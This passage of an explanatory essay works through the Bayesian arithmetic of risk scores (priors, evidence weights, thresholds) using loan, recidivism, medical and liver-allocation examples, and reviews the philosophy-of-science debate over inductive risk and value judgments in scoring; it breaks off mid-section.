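# Hidden value judgments in the priors, evidence weights and thresholds of AI-assisted scoring

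## How a score combines a prior, evidence weights and a threshold

A risk score is a number, computed from facts about a case, that estimates the probability of some event, called the outcome. Banks use scores to estimate the risk that a loan applicant will fail to repay, courts and prisons the risk that a person will be arrested again, and doctors the risk that a patient has or will develop a disease. The score is usually used to make a decision. A lender, for example, turns down applicants whose estimated risk is above a cut-off, or threshold.

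Most such scores start from a prior, which is the probability of the outcome estimated before anyone looks at the particular case. The prior is often a base rate, the share of some population in which the outcome occurs. Each piece of evidence about the case then moves the estimate up or down according to its weight. The lender compares the resulting estimate, called the posterior, with the threshold. A developer can get the inputs by counting past cases or by asking an expert or an AI model, and the arithmetic is the same either way.

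### Odds and Bayes' rule

In a hypothetical example, 10% of a lender's applicants default, meaning they fail to repay. Credit files show a recent missed payment for 60% of the applicants who will default and 10% of those who will repay. Among 1,000 applicants, the numbers are as follows.

| | Will default | Will repay | All | Share who default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent missed payment | 60 | 90 | 150 | 40% |
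| No recent missed payment | 40 | 810 | 850 | 4.7% |
| All applicants | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

A new applicant with a missed payment belongs in the top row, so the probability of default is 60 out of 150, or 40%. Readers who expected more have probably overlooked the base rate. A missed payment is six times as common among defaulters, but repayers outnumber defaulters nine to one, so 90 of the 150 people who missed a payment still repaid. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) describe base-rate neglect as prevalent even among experts, and some of the ten machine learning practitioners they interviewed struggled with the idea of a prior.

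The same result comes more quickly from odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 10% chance of default means odds of 10 to 90, or 1/9. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the outcome will occur than if it will not. For the missed payment it is 60% divided by 10%, which is 6. Bayes' rule in its odds form then reads:

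posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Here the odds are 1/9 × 6 = 2/3. Dividing odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability, and 2/3 divided by 5/3 is 40%, as in the table.

In *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a Second World War paper that Britain declassified decades later, Alan Turing (2015) called this the "factor principle", the "factor" being the likelihood ratio. He said that nearly all applications of probability to codebreaking depend on the principle.

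The rule separates the strength of the evidence from how common default is, which the 40% estimate combines. The likelihood ratio of 6 measures only the evidence. If only 1% of applicants defaulted, the same missed payment would give odds of 6/99, or a probability of just under 6%. The absence of a missed payment is also evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 40% divided by 90%, or 0.44, and it lowers the estimate from 10% to 4.7%.

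### Turning factors into points

With many pieces of evidence, the rule becomes a long multiplication. Taking logarithms turns this into addition, so each factor becomes a number of points. Turing measured these points in "decibans", which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor. In his example, he estimates the odds that a man died of heart failure. The man died in bed, which adds 4.3 decibans, his father died of heart failure, which adds 3.8, and his bedroom was on the ground floor, which adds 10. These total 18.1. Turing's prior odds of 1/4 count as −6, which leaves 12.1, or odds of about 16 to 1.

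Current work more often uses natural logarithms, and calls the logarithm of a likelihood ratio the weight of evidence. For the loan applicant, the prior is −2.20, the missed payment adds 1.79, and the sum of −0.41 is the logarithm of 2/3. The same number of points moves a probability by different amounts depending on where it starts. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, describe an applicant whose estimated risk rises from 10% to 20% once the lender sees how much of the available credit the applicant is using. The odds grow by a factor of 2.25, which has a logarithm of 0.81. The same 0.81 would move an applicant who started at 40% to 60%.

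Lenders have long worked this way. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024, text from March 2007), a chapter of the examiners' manual of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor, describes a scorecard as a table that assigns points to each answer on an application or entry in a credit report. The lender adds up the points to get the score. A high score means high risk on some scorecards and low risk on others, so readers need to know which convention a scorecard uses to interpret the sign of a weight.

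### The same numbers inside a regression

Developers seldom compute likelihood ratios one by one. The standard method is logistic regression, which searches for the formula of the following form that best fits a set of past cases:

log odds of the outcome = intercept + (coefficient × fact) + (coefficient × fact) + …

When Bayes' rule is written in logarithms, the regression's intercept corresponds to the prior, and each coefficient multiplied by its fact corresponds to an evidence weight. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues show that the match is exact only if the facts are independent of one another once the outcome is known. Without this or a similar assumption, nobody can work out the separate likelihood ratios from a fitted regression.

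How the developer codes the facts also affects what the intercept means. If the loan data record a missed payment as 1 and its absence as 0, the regression returns an intercept of −3.01 and a coefficient of 2.60. The intercept then corresponds to 4.7%, the starting point for an applicant with a clean record. If the developer first replaces the 1 and 0 with the evidence weights 1.79 and −0.81, the intercept is −2.20, which corresponds to the base rate of 10% for all applicants, and the coefficient is 1. Both versions give the applicant with a missed payment 40%. Conventional credit scorecards use the second coding. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) sets out the usual formula, which has the share of repayers on top of the fraction, so a positive weight there counts in the applicant's favour.

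Changing the base rate in the data shows what the intercept does. Outcomes such as default or cancer are fairly rare, so many developers rebalance their training data to have equal numbers of cases with and without the outcome. For the lender, this would raise the prior odds from 1/9 to 1, and the applicant with the missed payment would score 86%.

van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, measured the effect on 3,369 premenopausal women with tumours in or near the ovary, of which about 20% were malignant. Models trained on rebalanced data were no better at ranking the women by risk, and they strongly overestimated the probability of cancer. To make the estimates right on average, one would have had to lower them by between 1.32 and 1.50 on the log-odds scale. The prior log odds in the original training data,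 518 malignancies among 2,695 women, are −1.44. Nearly all of the error, in other words, was the base rate that the rebalancing had removed.

Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, repeated the comparison with several types of model on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, and again found worse probabilities and no improvement in ranking. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) explains that when a developer balances the data by discarding common cases, this essentially shifts the prior by a known amount, which a formula can undo. The same formula fails when the developer adds synthetic rare cases instead, because they also alter the evidence.

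### What adding the weights assumes

Adding points is correct only if each fact provides information that the others do not contain. More precisely, Turing required his three facts about the dead man to be independent of one another, both among men who die of heart failure and among men who die of something else.

Suppose the lender's file shows the same missed payment twice, once from its own records and once from a credit bureau. Adding 1.79 for each entry gives odds of 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. The correct probability is still 40%, because the second entry adds no information. Sudjianto and Burakov use duplicate records of this kind to show that a fact can have no weight once another is known, even though the two together are informative. A regression that includes both entries fits their combined effect, so it doesn't count the missed payment twice. But the data determine only the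 sum of the two coefficients, and any division of that sum between the entries predicts equally well.

Real credit files contain evidence that partly overlaps. Missed payments, recent applications for credit and heavy use of existing credit can all be signs of the same financial stress.

The opposite failure occurs when the significance of one fact depends on another. A conventional scorecard assigns the same weight of evidence to using 85% of available credit whether the applicant's file is fifteen years old and spotless or two years old with recent overdue accounts. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, the age of a file counted for or against an applicant depending on how much credit the applicant was using, and weights computed across the whole population often did not reflect this. More flexible models can capture such patterns, but they no longer fit on a single table of points.

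Simple addition can still be useful. Turing treated successive letters of a cipher as independent evidence while conceding that this was "not quite correct, but is a useful approximation". A lender can check how good the approximation is in a given case by comparing predicted defaults with actual defaults.

### The threshold, calibration and two kinds of error

Whether the applicant with a 40% posterior probability of default gets the loan also depends on the lender's threshold. In *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) distinguish estimating a risk, which they regard as a purely statistical task, from deciding what to do about it, which depends on how desirable one finds the different results. Suppose the lender loses twice as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. It will then refuse anyone whose probability of default is above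 one third, because its expected losses would exceed its expected earnings. It therefore refuses the applicant at 40% but lends to an applicant with no missed payment, whose probability of default is 4.7%.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) defines a method as calibrated if, among the people it gives a probability z, about a fraction z turn out to have the property in question. Of the 150 applicants the lender's score puts at 40%, 60 default, and of the 850 it puts at 4.7%, 40 default, so the score is calibrated. The FDIC chapter points out that most credit scores only rank people, and that a lender has to convert the ranks into default rates using its own records or a chart from a credit bureau.

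A calibrated score can still be nearly useless. Petersen and colleagues note that a model that always returns the base rate is perfectly calibrated. If our lender assigned a 10% default risk to all 1,000 applicants and exactly 100 defaulted, the score would be calibrated but would not help the lender decide whom to refuse.

A threshold will usually put some cases on the wrong side. A false positive is a case wrongly treated as one where the outcome will occur. Here the false positives are the 90 people with a missed payment whom the lender refuses but who would have repaid. A false negative is a case wrongly treated as one where the outcome will not occur, such as the 40 people with clean records who receive a loan and default. The false positive rate is the share of repayers whom the lender refuses, 90 out of 900, or 10%. The false negative rate is the share of defaulters whom it accepts,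 40 out of 100, or 40%. The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of refused applicants who would have repaid, which counts the same 90 people but out of 150, giving 60%.

Error rates depend on both the score and the threshold. In the ovarian tumour study, a model trained on the original data caught about 30% of the cancers and wrongly flagged 4% of the benign tumours at a threshold of 50%. When van den Goorbergh and colleagues kept the same probabilities but lowered the threshold to 19.2%, the rate of cancer in the training data, the model caught at least 69% of the cancers and wrongly flagged at least 22% of the benign tumours.

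### Why people call scores objective

Scores of this kind have a reputation for objectivity, and the reputation has a basis. Two applicants with identical files receive identical scores, no matter who handles the paperwork. Regulation B, the US rule against discrimination in lending, defines a credit scoring system as one that evaluates creditworthiness "mechanically" (GovInfo, 2022). Anyone with the records can also check the predictions afterwards. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) did so with the credit files of 301,536 people and found that serious delinquency became less common as scores rose in every population group it examined. It concluded that scoring "likely increases the consistency and objectivity of credit evaluation". The FDIC chapter likewise calls scoring an objective way to make lending decisions, and US law on federal prisons requires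 a risk assessment tool to be an "objective and statistically validated method" (PolicyRisk, *Title 18 Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, 2026).

The calculation behind a score is more consistent and easier to check than a loan officer's hunch, but somebody has to supply its numbers first. According to the same FDIC chapter, modelers must use judgment when they adopt methods, decide on characteristics and make adjustments.

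Before looking at three intercepted messages, Turing put the chance that a cipher followed a certain rule at about one in five million, a figure based partly on what he called "a complete guess" of 1/500. The evidence then brought the odds to about 60 to 1 in favour of the rule. If he had guessed 1/5,000 instead, an equally correct calculation would have given odds of about 6 to 1.

Turing's guess was about a fact he had no way to count. The lender's threshold of one third is different because it depends on what a default costs compared with what a repaid loan earns, and an applicant who needs the loan might weigh the harm of a mistaken refusal differently. Philosophers dispute whether choices like these are value judgments, but a simpler question applies to every number in the example (the 10%, the 60% against 10%, and the one third): could informed people set it differently without making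 a factual error?

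## When a choice of number is a value judgment

Informed people can disagree about a number in a score because they believe different things about the facts or because they care about different things. The number rests on a value judgment only in the second case. A value judgment is a choice whose justification depends on what is good, fair or important, and not only on what is true. Philosophers of science have debated since the mid-twentieth century whether experts can supply numbers without making such judgments, and several have recently applied the debate to machine learning.

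*Inductive risk* (Dressel 2022) defines the value-free ideal, the position under dispute, as the view that scientists should avoid significant non-epistemic value judgments, as far as possible, when they make genuinely scientific choices. Non-epistemic values are moral, social, political or commercial aims, as opposed to epistemic aims such as accuracy. Under the ideal, scientists may choose topics they think important, and anyone may use the results for any purpose. The ideal covers only the steps in between, such as choosing a model and weighing the evidence.

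Dressel gives two reasons why people want such a rule. Scientists whose results depend on their own values narrow other people's options without asking them, and nobody can learn how the world is from how they would like it to be. Both reasons apply to scores. A developer who raises every estimated risk a little, to be safe, imposes that caution on every lender who buys the score. Lowering poor applicants' estimated risk in the hope that they will repay doesn't make them repay.

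### The argument from inductive risk

The best-known argument against the ideal comes from a short paper that the philosopher Richard Rudner published in 1953. It has four premises.

1. Scientists, in their work as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
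4. How strong is strong enough depends on how serious, in an ethical sense, a mistake would be.

Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgments as part of the scientific method itself, not because they are imperfect people. Philosophers now use the term inductive risk for the chance of harm from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. *Values and evidence* (Parker and Winsberg, 2017) illustrates the fourth premise with a parachute manufacturer, which needs strong evidence that every parachute in a batch will open, and a shampoo manufacturer, which can accept much weaker evidence that customers will like a new bottle.

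The lender in the loan example is in the same position. When it refuses the applicant with a 40% probability of default, it treats that person as a future defaulter, and its standard of evidence is its threshold of one third. If defaults cost it less, the lender would require more evidence before refusing, although the applicant's probability of default would still be 40%.

In 2000 the philosopher Heather Douglas extended the argument from the final acceptance of a hypothesis to the choices researchers make along the way. On Parker and Winsberg's account, she holds that non-epistemic values may properly influence a choice of method when nobody knows which option would give the most accurate results, the options make different errors more likely, and some of those errors would be especially bad. Suppose a researcher is testing whether a chemical causes cancer and some tumours are hard to classify.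 Counting the doubtful ones as malignant makes it less likely that a dangerous chemical will pass as safe, but makes a false alarm more likely.

Choices like this are hard to see in the result because they come before anyone computes a probability. The lender's 10% base rate depends on how someone sorted past loans into defaults and repayments, including loans whose status was in dispute when the records closed.

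### Reporting a probability instead

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 by rejecting the first premise, arguing that a scientist's job is not to accept or reject hypotheses. His example was a polio vaccine that might contain active virus. The same mistake would have very different consequences for a doctor about to vaccinate a child and a veterinarian about to vaccinate a monkey. A scientist who declares the vaccine safe or unsafe once and for all will serve one of them badly. If the scientist reports only the probability that it is safe, each can apply a suitable threshold.

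Credit scoring can follow the same division of labour. A credit bureau can give a mortgage lender and a phone company the same 40% risk estimate and let each decide how much risk to accept.

Most philosophers read this arrangement as Jeffrey's own recommendation, but Stephanie Harvard and Eric Winsberg doubted that reading in 2022. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in Machine Learning*, recounts their case. Jeffrey wrote that we "seem to have been driven to" the view once we deny that scientists accept hypotheses, and he thought it had "great difficulties" because there was no satisfying theory of how evidence confirms a hypothesis. Sterkenburg points to a more practical difficulty for people who treat probabilities as personal degrees of belief, which is that someone who has a probability may still struggle to supply one for a model.

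Rudner had anticipated the reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 40% still accepts the hypothesis that 40% is the right degree of confidence, and that this hypothesis can also be wrong. *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (Johnson, 2024) describes the usual answer from Jeffrey's side, which is that a probability simply reflects how confident a person is, so the person performs no act of acceptance that could carry a risk.

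This answer works for an ideal reasoner who already has an exact degree of confidence in everything, but it is less convincing for an analyst who has to produce a number by a deadline.

### Where the probabilities come from

Daniel Steel argued in 2015 that real people's degrees of belief are often vague, unreasonable or missing. They therefore have to decide how to represent the priors and likelihoods that Bayes' rule needs, often by picking a standard mathematical form such as a uniform or normal distribution. Steel held that inductive risk can bear on those decisions too.

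A hypothetical new loan product shows how much the choice of prior can matter. Of the first 20 borrowers, 4 have defaulted. One analyst starts by treating every default rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which is equivalent to having already seen two loans, one of which defaulted. Another starts from the lender's usual default rate of 10% and gives it the weight of 20 earlier loans, two of which defaulted. Both apply Bayes' rule correctly, but the first estimates a default rate of 5 out of 22, or 23%, and the second estimates 6 out of 40, or 15%. After 2,000 loans with 400 defaults, both would estimate about 20%, but the lender has to set its terms before then.

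Parker and Winsberg reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. In principle, a scientist should compute the probability of a hypothesis from the new evidence and everything already known. For a complicated system this is impossible, so scientists use a simplified model in place of much of what they know. The simplifications that model builders accept depend on what they most want to get right, which often depends on social interests. A national weather agency, for example, may care more about rain at home than abroad. With other priorities, it would have built a somewhat different model and got a somewhat different probability from the same evidence.

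A defender of Jeffrey could answer that careful scientists would correct for these distortions. Parker and Winsberg reply that the builders of a large model often do not know all of the distortions. Teams develop such models in layers over many years, and a later layer may compensate for errors in an earlier one. A defender could also say that the effect is too small to matter. That is more plausible for the quantities the builders cared about than for others that they or later users take from the model.

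This influence differs from wishful thinking, because giving priority to rainfall in Germany does not lead German meteorologists to push the estimated chance of rain in Hamburg up or down. It can still disadvantage people whose interests did not shape the model. Parker and Winsberg describe African countries that depend on global forecasts from North America and Western Europe, where the modellers did not give priority to African rainfall. People in those African countries might get less reliable warnings of floods and droughts. A similar problem could arise in lending if a developer tuned a score for borrowers with long credit histories and then sold it for use on everyone.

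Reporting a range can weaken the effect without removing it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, calls an outcome "likely" when it puts the probability above 66%. Under one emissions scenario, every model projection showed more than 2 °C of warming by 2100, and the panel called that outcome likely. Parker and Winsberg think it would probably have used the same word if only 96% of the projections had agreed, so small differences between models would not have changed the conclusion. But somebody has to fit their beliefs into the available ranges, and the philosopher Katie Steele argued in 2012 that doing so can require a value judgment.

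### Defences of the value-free ideal

Brown (2024) reports in *For Values in Science* that philosophers who specialise in the subject are close to a consensus that the value-free ideal is untenable. Brown reviews many recent defences of the ideal and finds that they generally fail. Some philosophers still disagree. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, argues that Douglas and others have never refuted Jeffrey's objection, and Hatchwell (2024), in *Individual values and inductive risk*, aims to give new reasons for the Bayesian alternative. Brian MacGillivray defended the ideal for risk assessment in particular. In *Comment* (2020), Hicks, Jessey Wright and P.D. Magnus concede that MacGillivray's criticisms work against some formulations of Rudner's argument but hold that they do not answer its main concerns.

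Dressel's contribution is to test the argument on the kind of person Rudner had in mind, a perfect scientist. This scientist knows all the available evidence, reasons without bias and puts the advancement of science first. Dressel asks what threshold of probability such a scientist should require before acting on a claim, and derives it from how good or bad the four possible results would be:

threshold = (averted error − error) ÷ [(averted error − error) + (truth − missed truth)]

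Each term stands for the expected value of a result. "Truth" and "error" are the results of acting on a claim that turns out true or false, respectively, and "missed truth" and "averted error" are the results of not acting on it. The formula also gives the lender's threshold. The claim is that the applicant will default, and acting on it means refusing the loan, which is worth 0 either way. If the lender makes the loan, it earns 1 from an applicant who repays (averted error) and loses 2 on one who defaults (missed truth). The threshold is therefore 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or one third.

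Dressel then separates the scientific value of each result from its value to the rest of the world. A perfect scientist can choose to count only the scientific value, so Rudner's argument fails to show that such a scientist must use non-epistemic values. It works better as an argument about what the scientist should do. If two options are equally good for science and one is better for the public, choosing at random would risk losing the public benefit without any gain for science. Dressel thinks such ties are more common than they seem, because in young fields nobody knows which option will prove more fruitful, and because an honest probability is often a range such as 30 to 40%. But when one option is clearly better for science, the perfect scientist should take it.

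Little of this defence applies to a lender's threshold. A lender deciding whom to refuse has no scientific result to protect, and the values in its formula are amounts of money. Dressel's argument is more useful to the developer who estimates the 40% and could aim solely to get the probability right.

### The argument applied to machine learning

In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey that Johnson cites, 40% of respondents thought that computer programs could make decisions without human bias. Johnson asks whether even an engineer with superhuman abilities and no worldly pressures could build such a program. Her answer starts from underdetermination, the fact that any finite set of data is compatible with many general conclusions. Past loans alone do not determine which formula to use for future applicants. The engineer has to add assumptions, such as that future borrowers will resemble past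 ones or that a simple formula is preferable to a complicated one.

Johnson disputes the claim, which a defender of the value-free ideal would make, that these assumptions are purely epistemic. Drawing on the philosopher Helen Longino, Johnson argues that nobody can cleanly separate epistemic standards, such as the accuracy, consistency and simplicity on Thomas Kuhn's well-known list, from non-epistemic ones, because people's reasons for preferring one standard to another often refer to social aims. A standard can also take on the values of its surroundings. The US regulator approved the sleeping drug Ambien in 1992, with the same recommended dose for men and women, after trials that ignored average differences in metabolism between them. Some twenty years later, researchers found that doctors had been prescribing nearly twice as much as women should take. Johnson regards the single dose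 as a case of simplicity that assumed the male body was the standard one.

Johnson also applies Rudner's argument to image recognition, writing that there is "no such thing as accuracy neat". A program that detects people could be acceptable at 75% accuracy for switching on office lights, but a self-driving car needs near-perfect accuracy.

Johnson considers applying Jeffrey's argument to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending for US judges. The developer's guide makes the score the first of five steps and leaves interpretation and planning to practitioners, so one could say that only the judge takes the inductive risk. Johnson answers that such scores do influence judges' rulings. She grants that a computer may come closer than a person to an ideal Bayesian reasoner, and that assigning probabilities alone might therefore still be value-free, but most programs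 in use also sort people into classes.

Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, looks for values in the work of building such tools, where each design decision involves trade-offs. Sterkenburg lists the six stages at which Biddle finds them:

- framing the problem
- choosing the data and what the model should be able to do
- balancing accuracy against ease of explanation
- choosing a conception of fairness
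- choosing the form of the output
- deciding how open to be when the tool goes into use

Sterkenburg notes that Biddle uses the word "algorithm" both for the procedure that learns from data and for the finished model. The distinction matters because a lender may apply a standard learning procedure that thousands of others use for unrelated purposes, and still make a contestable value judgment when it decides that the resulting model is good enough.

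Values can also enter during training. Sterkenburg reports that the philosopher Koray Karaca argued in 2021 that cost-sensitive training is the main way social values shape models that sort cases into two classes. Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors on past cases. Ordinarily every error counts the same, but in cost-sensitive training the developer makes some kinds of error count more than others.

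Suppose the loan developer counts each default twice in training, because a default costs twice as much as a repaid loan earns. The prior odds rise from 1/9 to 2/9, and the odds for the applicant with a missed payment rise from 2/3 to 4/3, which is a probability of 57%. The lender can now use a threshold of 50% and refuse the same people it would have refused with a threshold of one third on the original probabilities. But the judgment about costs has moved from the threshold, where anyone can see it, into the 57%, which looks like an estimate of risk even though only 40% of applicants with that score will default.

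The lender may not know what the developer did. If it applies its own threshold of one third to the altered scores, it will refuse everyone whose true probability of default is above 20%, as though a default cost four times what a repaid loan earns. *A consequence oriented critique of the argument from inductive risk* raises the worry that decisions will be skewed if scientists and policymakers both account for social consequences. It adds that scientists are not well placed to make social decisions. The risk of skewed decisions is a good practical reason to keep the consequences of errors out of estimated probabilities, even for someone who thinks Rudner was right.

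### Neutral priors and honest ones

In a paper revised in December 2025, Sterkenburg examines how much of Johnson's case follows from underdetermination alone. He agrees that no prior is neutral. Any prior favours some possibilities over others, as do the assumptions built into other learning methods. The no-free-lunch theorems show that every learning method performs badly in some possible situations.

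A prior need not express a moral or political preference. Suppose a chemist believes that each crystalline substance has a single characteristic form. After examining the crystals in one sample of a salt, the chemist can conclude that all samples of the salt very probably share their form. This conclusion depends heavily on the prior, but the chemist adopted the prior because it seemed true. Sterkenburg says that a prior of this kind, meant as an honest statement of belief about the facts, has an epistemic motivation. He also rejects the idea that values must settle whatever the evidence leaves open. If nothing can ultimately justify an inductive assumption, as David Hume's sceptical argument suggests, moral and political values cannot justify it either.

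On his account, values enter when somebody has to write the belief down and compute with it. In Bayesian machine learning, the need to finish the computation usually limits developers to a few default families of priors. His main example is a 1989 program that Yann LeCun and colleagues designed to read handwritten digits and trained on postcodes from US mail. They had an epistemic reason for part of the design, which built in their knowledge that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is probably worth detecting elsewhere. But their training method could not directly minimise the number of misread digits, so they minimised a smoother measure of error instead, a choice the evidence did not force on them.

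Whether convenience counts as a value in the relevant sense is disputed. Henschen treats pragmatic reasons as distinct from value-laden ones, while Brown considers them no less problematic than other non-epistemic values. Sterkenburg leaves the question open and sets aside the argument from inductive risk, which he describes as generally considered the strongest argument for values in science. His paper therefore weakens the case that everything in a model is value-laden, but it does not show that thresholds or error costs are value-free.

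### Four senses of "value-laden"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word itself. Sterkenburg relies on the philosopher Zina Ward's 2021 distinction between four ways values can be connected with a choice.

Values can help cause a choice. The lender wanted to make money, so it commissioned a score, and someone had to estimate a base rate. In this sense every number in the score is value-laden, even the average of a column. A choice can also be value-laden because it affects things people care about, as when an error in the base rate harms someone. Ward considers both senses trivial for choices that carry inductive risk, and calls the claim that such choices affect goods in the world "basically tautological".

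In the other two senses, a value is a reason for a choice. It can be the motive, which is the reason that moved the person, or the justification, which is a reason that supports the choice. Ward gives the example of a politician who votes for better healthcare benefits for elderly people because he owns a nursing home company. His motive is profit, but he can cite a good justification, which is that the existing system is inadequate.

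In scoring, too, a person's motive for reporting a number can differ from what justifies it. An analyst might report a base rate of 10% to please a sales manager who was hoping for a low figure. The motive is bad, but the number is still justified if the loan records show 100 defaults in 1,000 applications. Records alone cannot justify the threshold, because anyone arguing for it has to consider what the lender, the applicant or somebody else stands to lose.

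*The scope and force of epistemic risk*, a 2016 blog post, reports a worry that Joyce Havstad raised in an exchange with Matt Brown. If inductive risk is present in almost every scientific decision, pointing it out does not show which decisions need a discussion of values. This worry matters for anyone reviewing a score.

### Three questions to ask about a number

Three questions can help a reviewer tell which numbers in a score reflect value judgments. Would more data settle the number? Would people with the same data but different aims set it differently? Would changing it shift harm from one party to another?

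| | Would more data settle it? | Would different aims change it? | Does it shift harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior: 10% | Yes, once the population and the definition of default are fixed | No | Yes |
| Weight of a missed payment: likelihood ratio of 6 | Yes, on the same condition | No | Yes |
| Threshold: one third | No | Yes | Yes |

The harm column is the same throughout, so harm alone is a poor test of whether a choice is a value judgment. Harm corresponds to Ward's trivial sense, in which a choice affects things people care about. If the prior were below 7.7%, the applicant with the missed payment would fall below the threshold and get the loan, so a mistake about the prior could hurt either the applicant or the lender. The remedy is a better count. With 100 defaults in 1,000 applications, the 95% confidence interval for the default rate is about 8% to 12%. A bank and a consumer group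 that examine the same records should agree on that range, whatever they think about lending.

They might disagree if there were few records, as with the new loan product, but not necessarily because their moral or commercial aims differ. Pettigrew (2021), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, argues that people with different attitudes to epistemic risk can rationally hold different probabilities on the same evidence. Two honest analysts could therefore choose different priors even if they agreed on how much profit and fairness matter. A reviewer should ask for their reasons before assuming that their values differ.

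The same lender's records settle the likelihood ratio of 6. If there are no records and an expert has to supply the ratio, whether someone else can use that number is a further question. The answer in the second column also changes if the weight serves a different purpose. A regulator might cap the ratio at 3 because many missed payments follow a hospital stay and it considers it unfair to penalise them heavily. The applicant's estimated risk would fall to 25%, and the lender would grant the loan. The regulator could defend that cap as fair, but not as a better estimate of how often people with missed payments default.

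The data can't determine some numbers, but choosing them involves no significant value judgment. One example is how a regression divides weight between duplicate entries for the same missed payment. Each applicant's score stays the same however the weight is divided, so the choice doesn't affect who gets a loan, and the developer can use whichever division is convenient.

For the threshold, by contrast, data can show how much the lender loses on a default and earns on a repaid loan, but not how much the applicant's interests should count or who should decide that. Suppose a consumer group thinks that refusing an applicant who would have repaid harms the applicant as much as the lender. A mistaken refusal then counts as a loss of 2 in total, the same as a default, and the threshold rises to one half. All 150 applicants with a missed payment would get loans. The 90 who repay would be better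 off, and the lender would earn 90 from them and lose 120 on the 60 who default. Default also harms the borrower, and anyone who counts that harm as well will want a lower threshold than the consumer group's.

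## Choosing the outcome, the population and the prior

Before the lender can calculate a 10% base rate, somebody has to decide what counts as a default, how long to wait for one, and which past borrowers are enough like the new applicant. Developers make most of these decisions before they choose any evidence, and the rest of the score depends on them.

### What counts as the outcome

A developer can train a score only on recorded events, which may differ from the events a decision-maker cares about. A court wants to know whether a person will commit another crime, but its records contain arrests and convictions.

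Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 people on probation, and 40 people in each commit a new offence within two years. Police patrol the first neighbourhood heavily and arrest 20 of the 40 there, but only 10 in the second. A score that predicts arrest will start people from the first neighbourhood at 20% and people from the second at 10%, although they are equally likely to reoffend. A calibration check will not catch this, because it compares the predictions with the same arrest records.

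Researchers can study the factual question of whether arrests follow offences equally closely in both places by surveying people about crimes they have suffered or committed, but deciding which offences should count is a value judgment. A tool that predicts any new offence can give a likely shoplifter and a likely attacker the same number. OxRec, a tool that Dutch probation officers used until February 2026, gives one probability for any reoffending and another for violent reoffending, so its users have to decide which one matters. The Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate, in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), found OxRec estimates in 97 published court rulings, and all 97 concerned any reoffending.

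A well-known case of a badly chosen outcome comes from US health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan, 2019) examined a commercial score that health systems used to pick patients for extra help with complex conditions. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. The score predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year and did not use race as an input.

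The researchers compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as white. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8. The score predicted cost accurately, but Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of illnesses, largely because they had less access to care, so the score understated how ill they were. If the program had enrolled equally sick patients equally often, the Black share of automatic enrolments would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

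The researchers then trained new scores on the same data, changing only the outcome. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the score predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. Working with the score's manufacturer, the researchers also tried an outcome that combined health with cost, which cut the bias by 84%.

The study refuted the factual assumption that cost reflects illness equally well in both groups. Whether a program should help the sickest patients, those who will cost most or those who would benefit most is a value judgment. An insurer that wants to spend less could defend predicting cost, but it would then have to say that saving money is the program's purpose.

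### How far ahead to look

Every outcome also needs a time limit. The inspectorate gives a fictional example of OxRec's output in which a person has a 25% chance of reoffending within one year and a 36% chance within two. OxRec's medium-risk band runs from 30% to 50%, so the same person would be low-risk over one year and medium-risk over two.

The UK's system for allocating donated livers shows how much can depend on the deadline. The UK used to offer livers to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre gave priority to the patients in greatest need (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*). Since 2018 a national scheme has offered most livers according to a Transplant Benefit Score. Allen and colleagues built one statistical model of how long patients survive on the waiting list and another of how long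 they survive after a transplant. They then simulated outcomes for a separate group of patients under each model alone and under the score, which combines the two.

Each way of ranking patients for a liver transplant reflects a different view of what the organ should be used for. Ranking them by expected survival on the waiting list puts the sickest first, while ranking them by expected survival after a transplant favours those who will do best with the organ. The Transplant Benefit Score ranks them by the difference between the two, which is the extra life the transplant would give, but it counts only the next five years.

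Two hypothetical patients show why the limit matters. Without a transplant, the younger one would live 4 years and the older one 2. With a transplant, the younger one would live 30 years and the older one 10.

| | Years without transplant | Years with transplant | Gain within five years | Gain over a lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger patient | 4 | 30 | 1 | 26 |
| Older patient | 2 | 10 | 3 | 8 |

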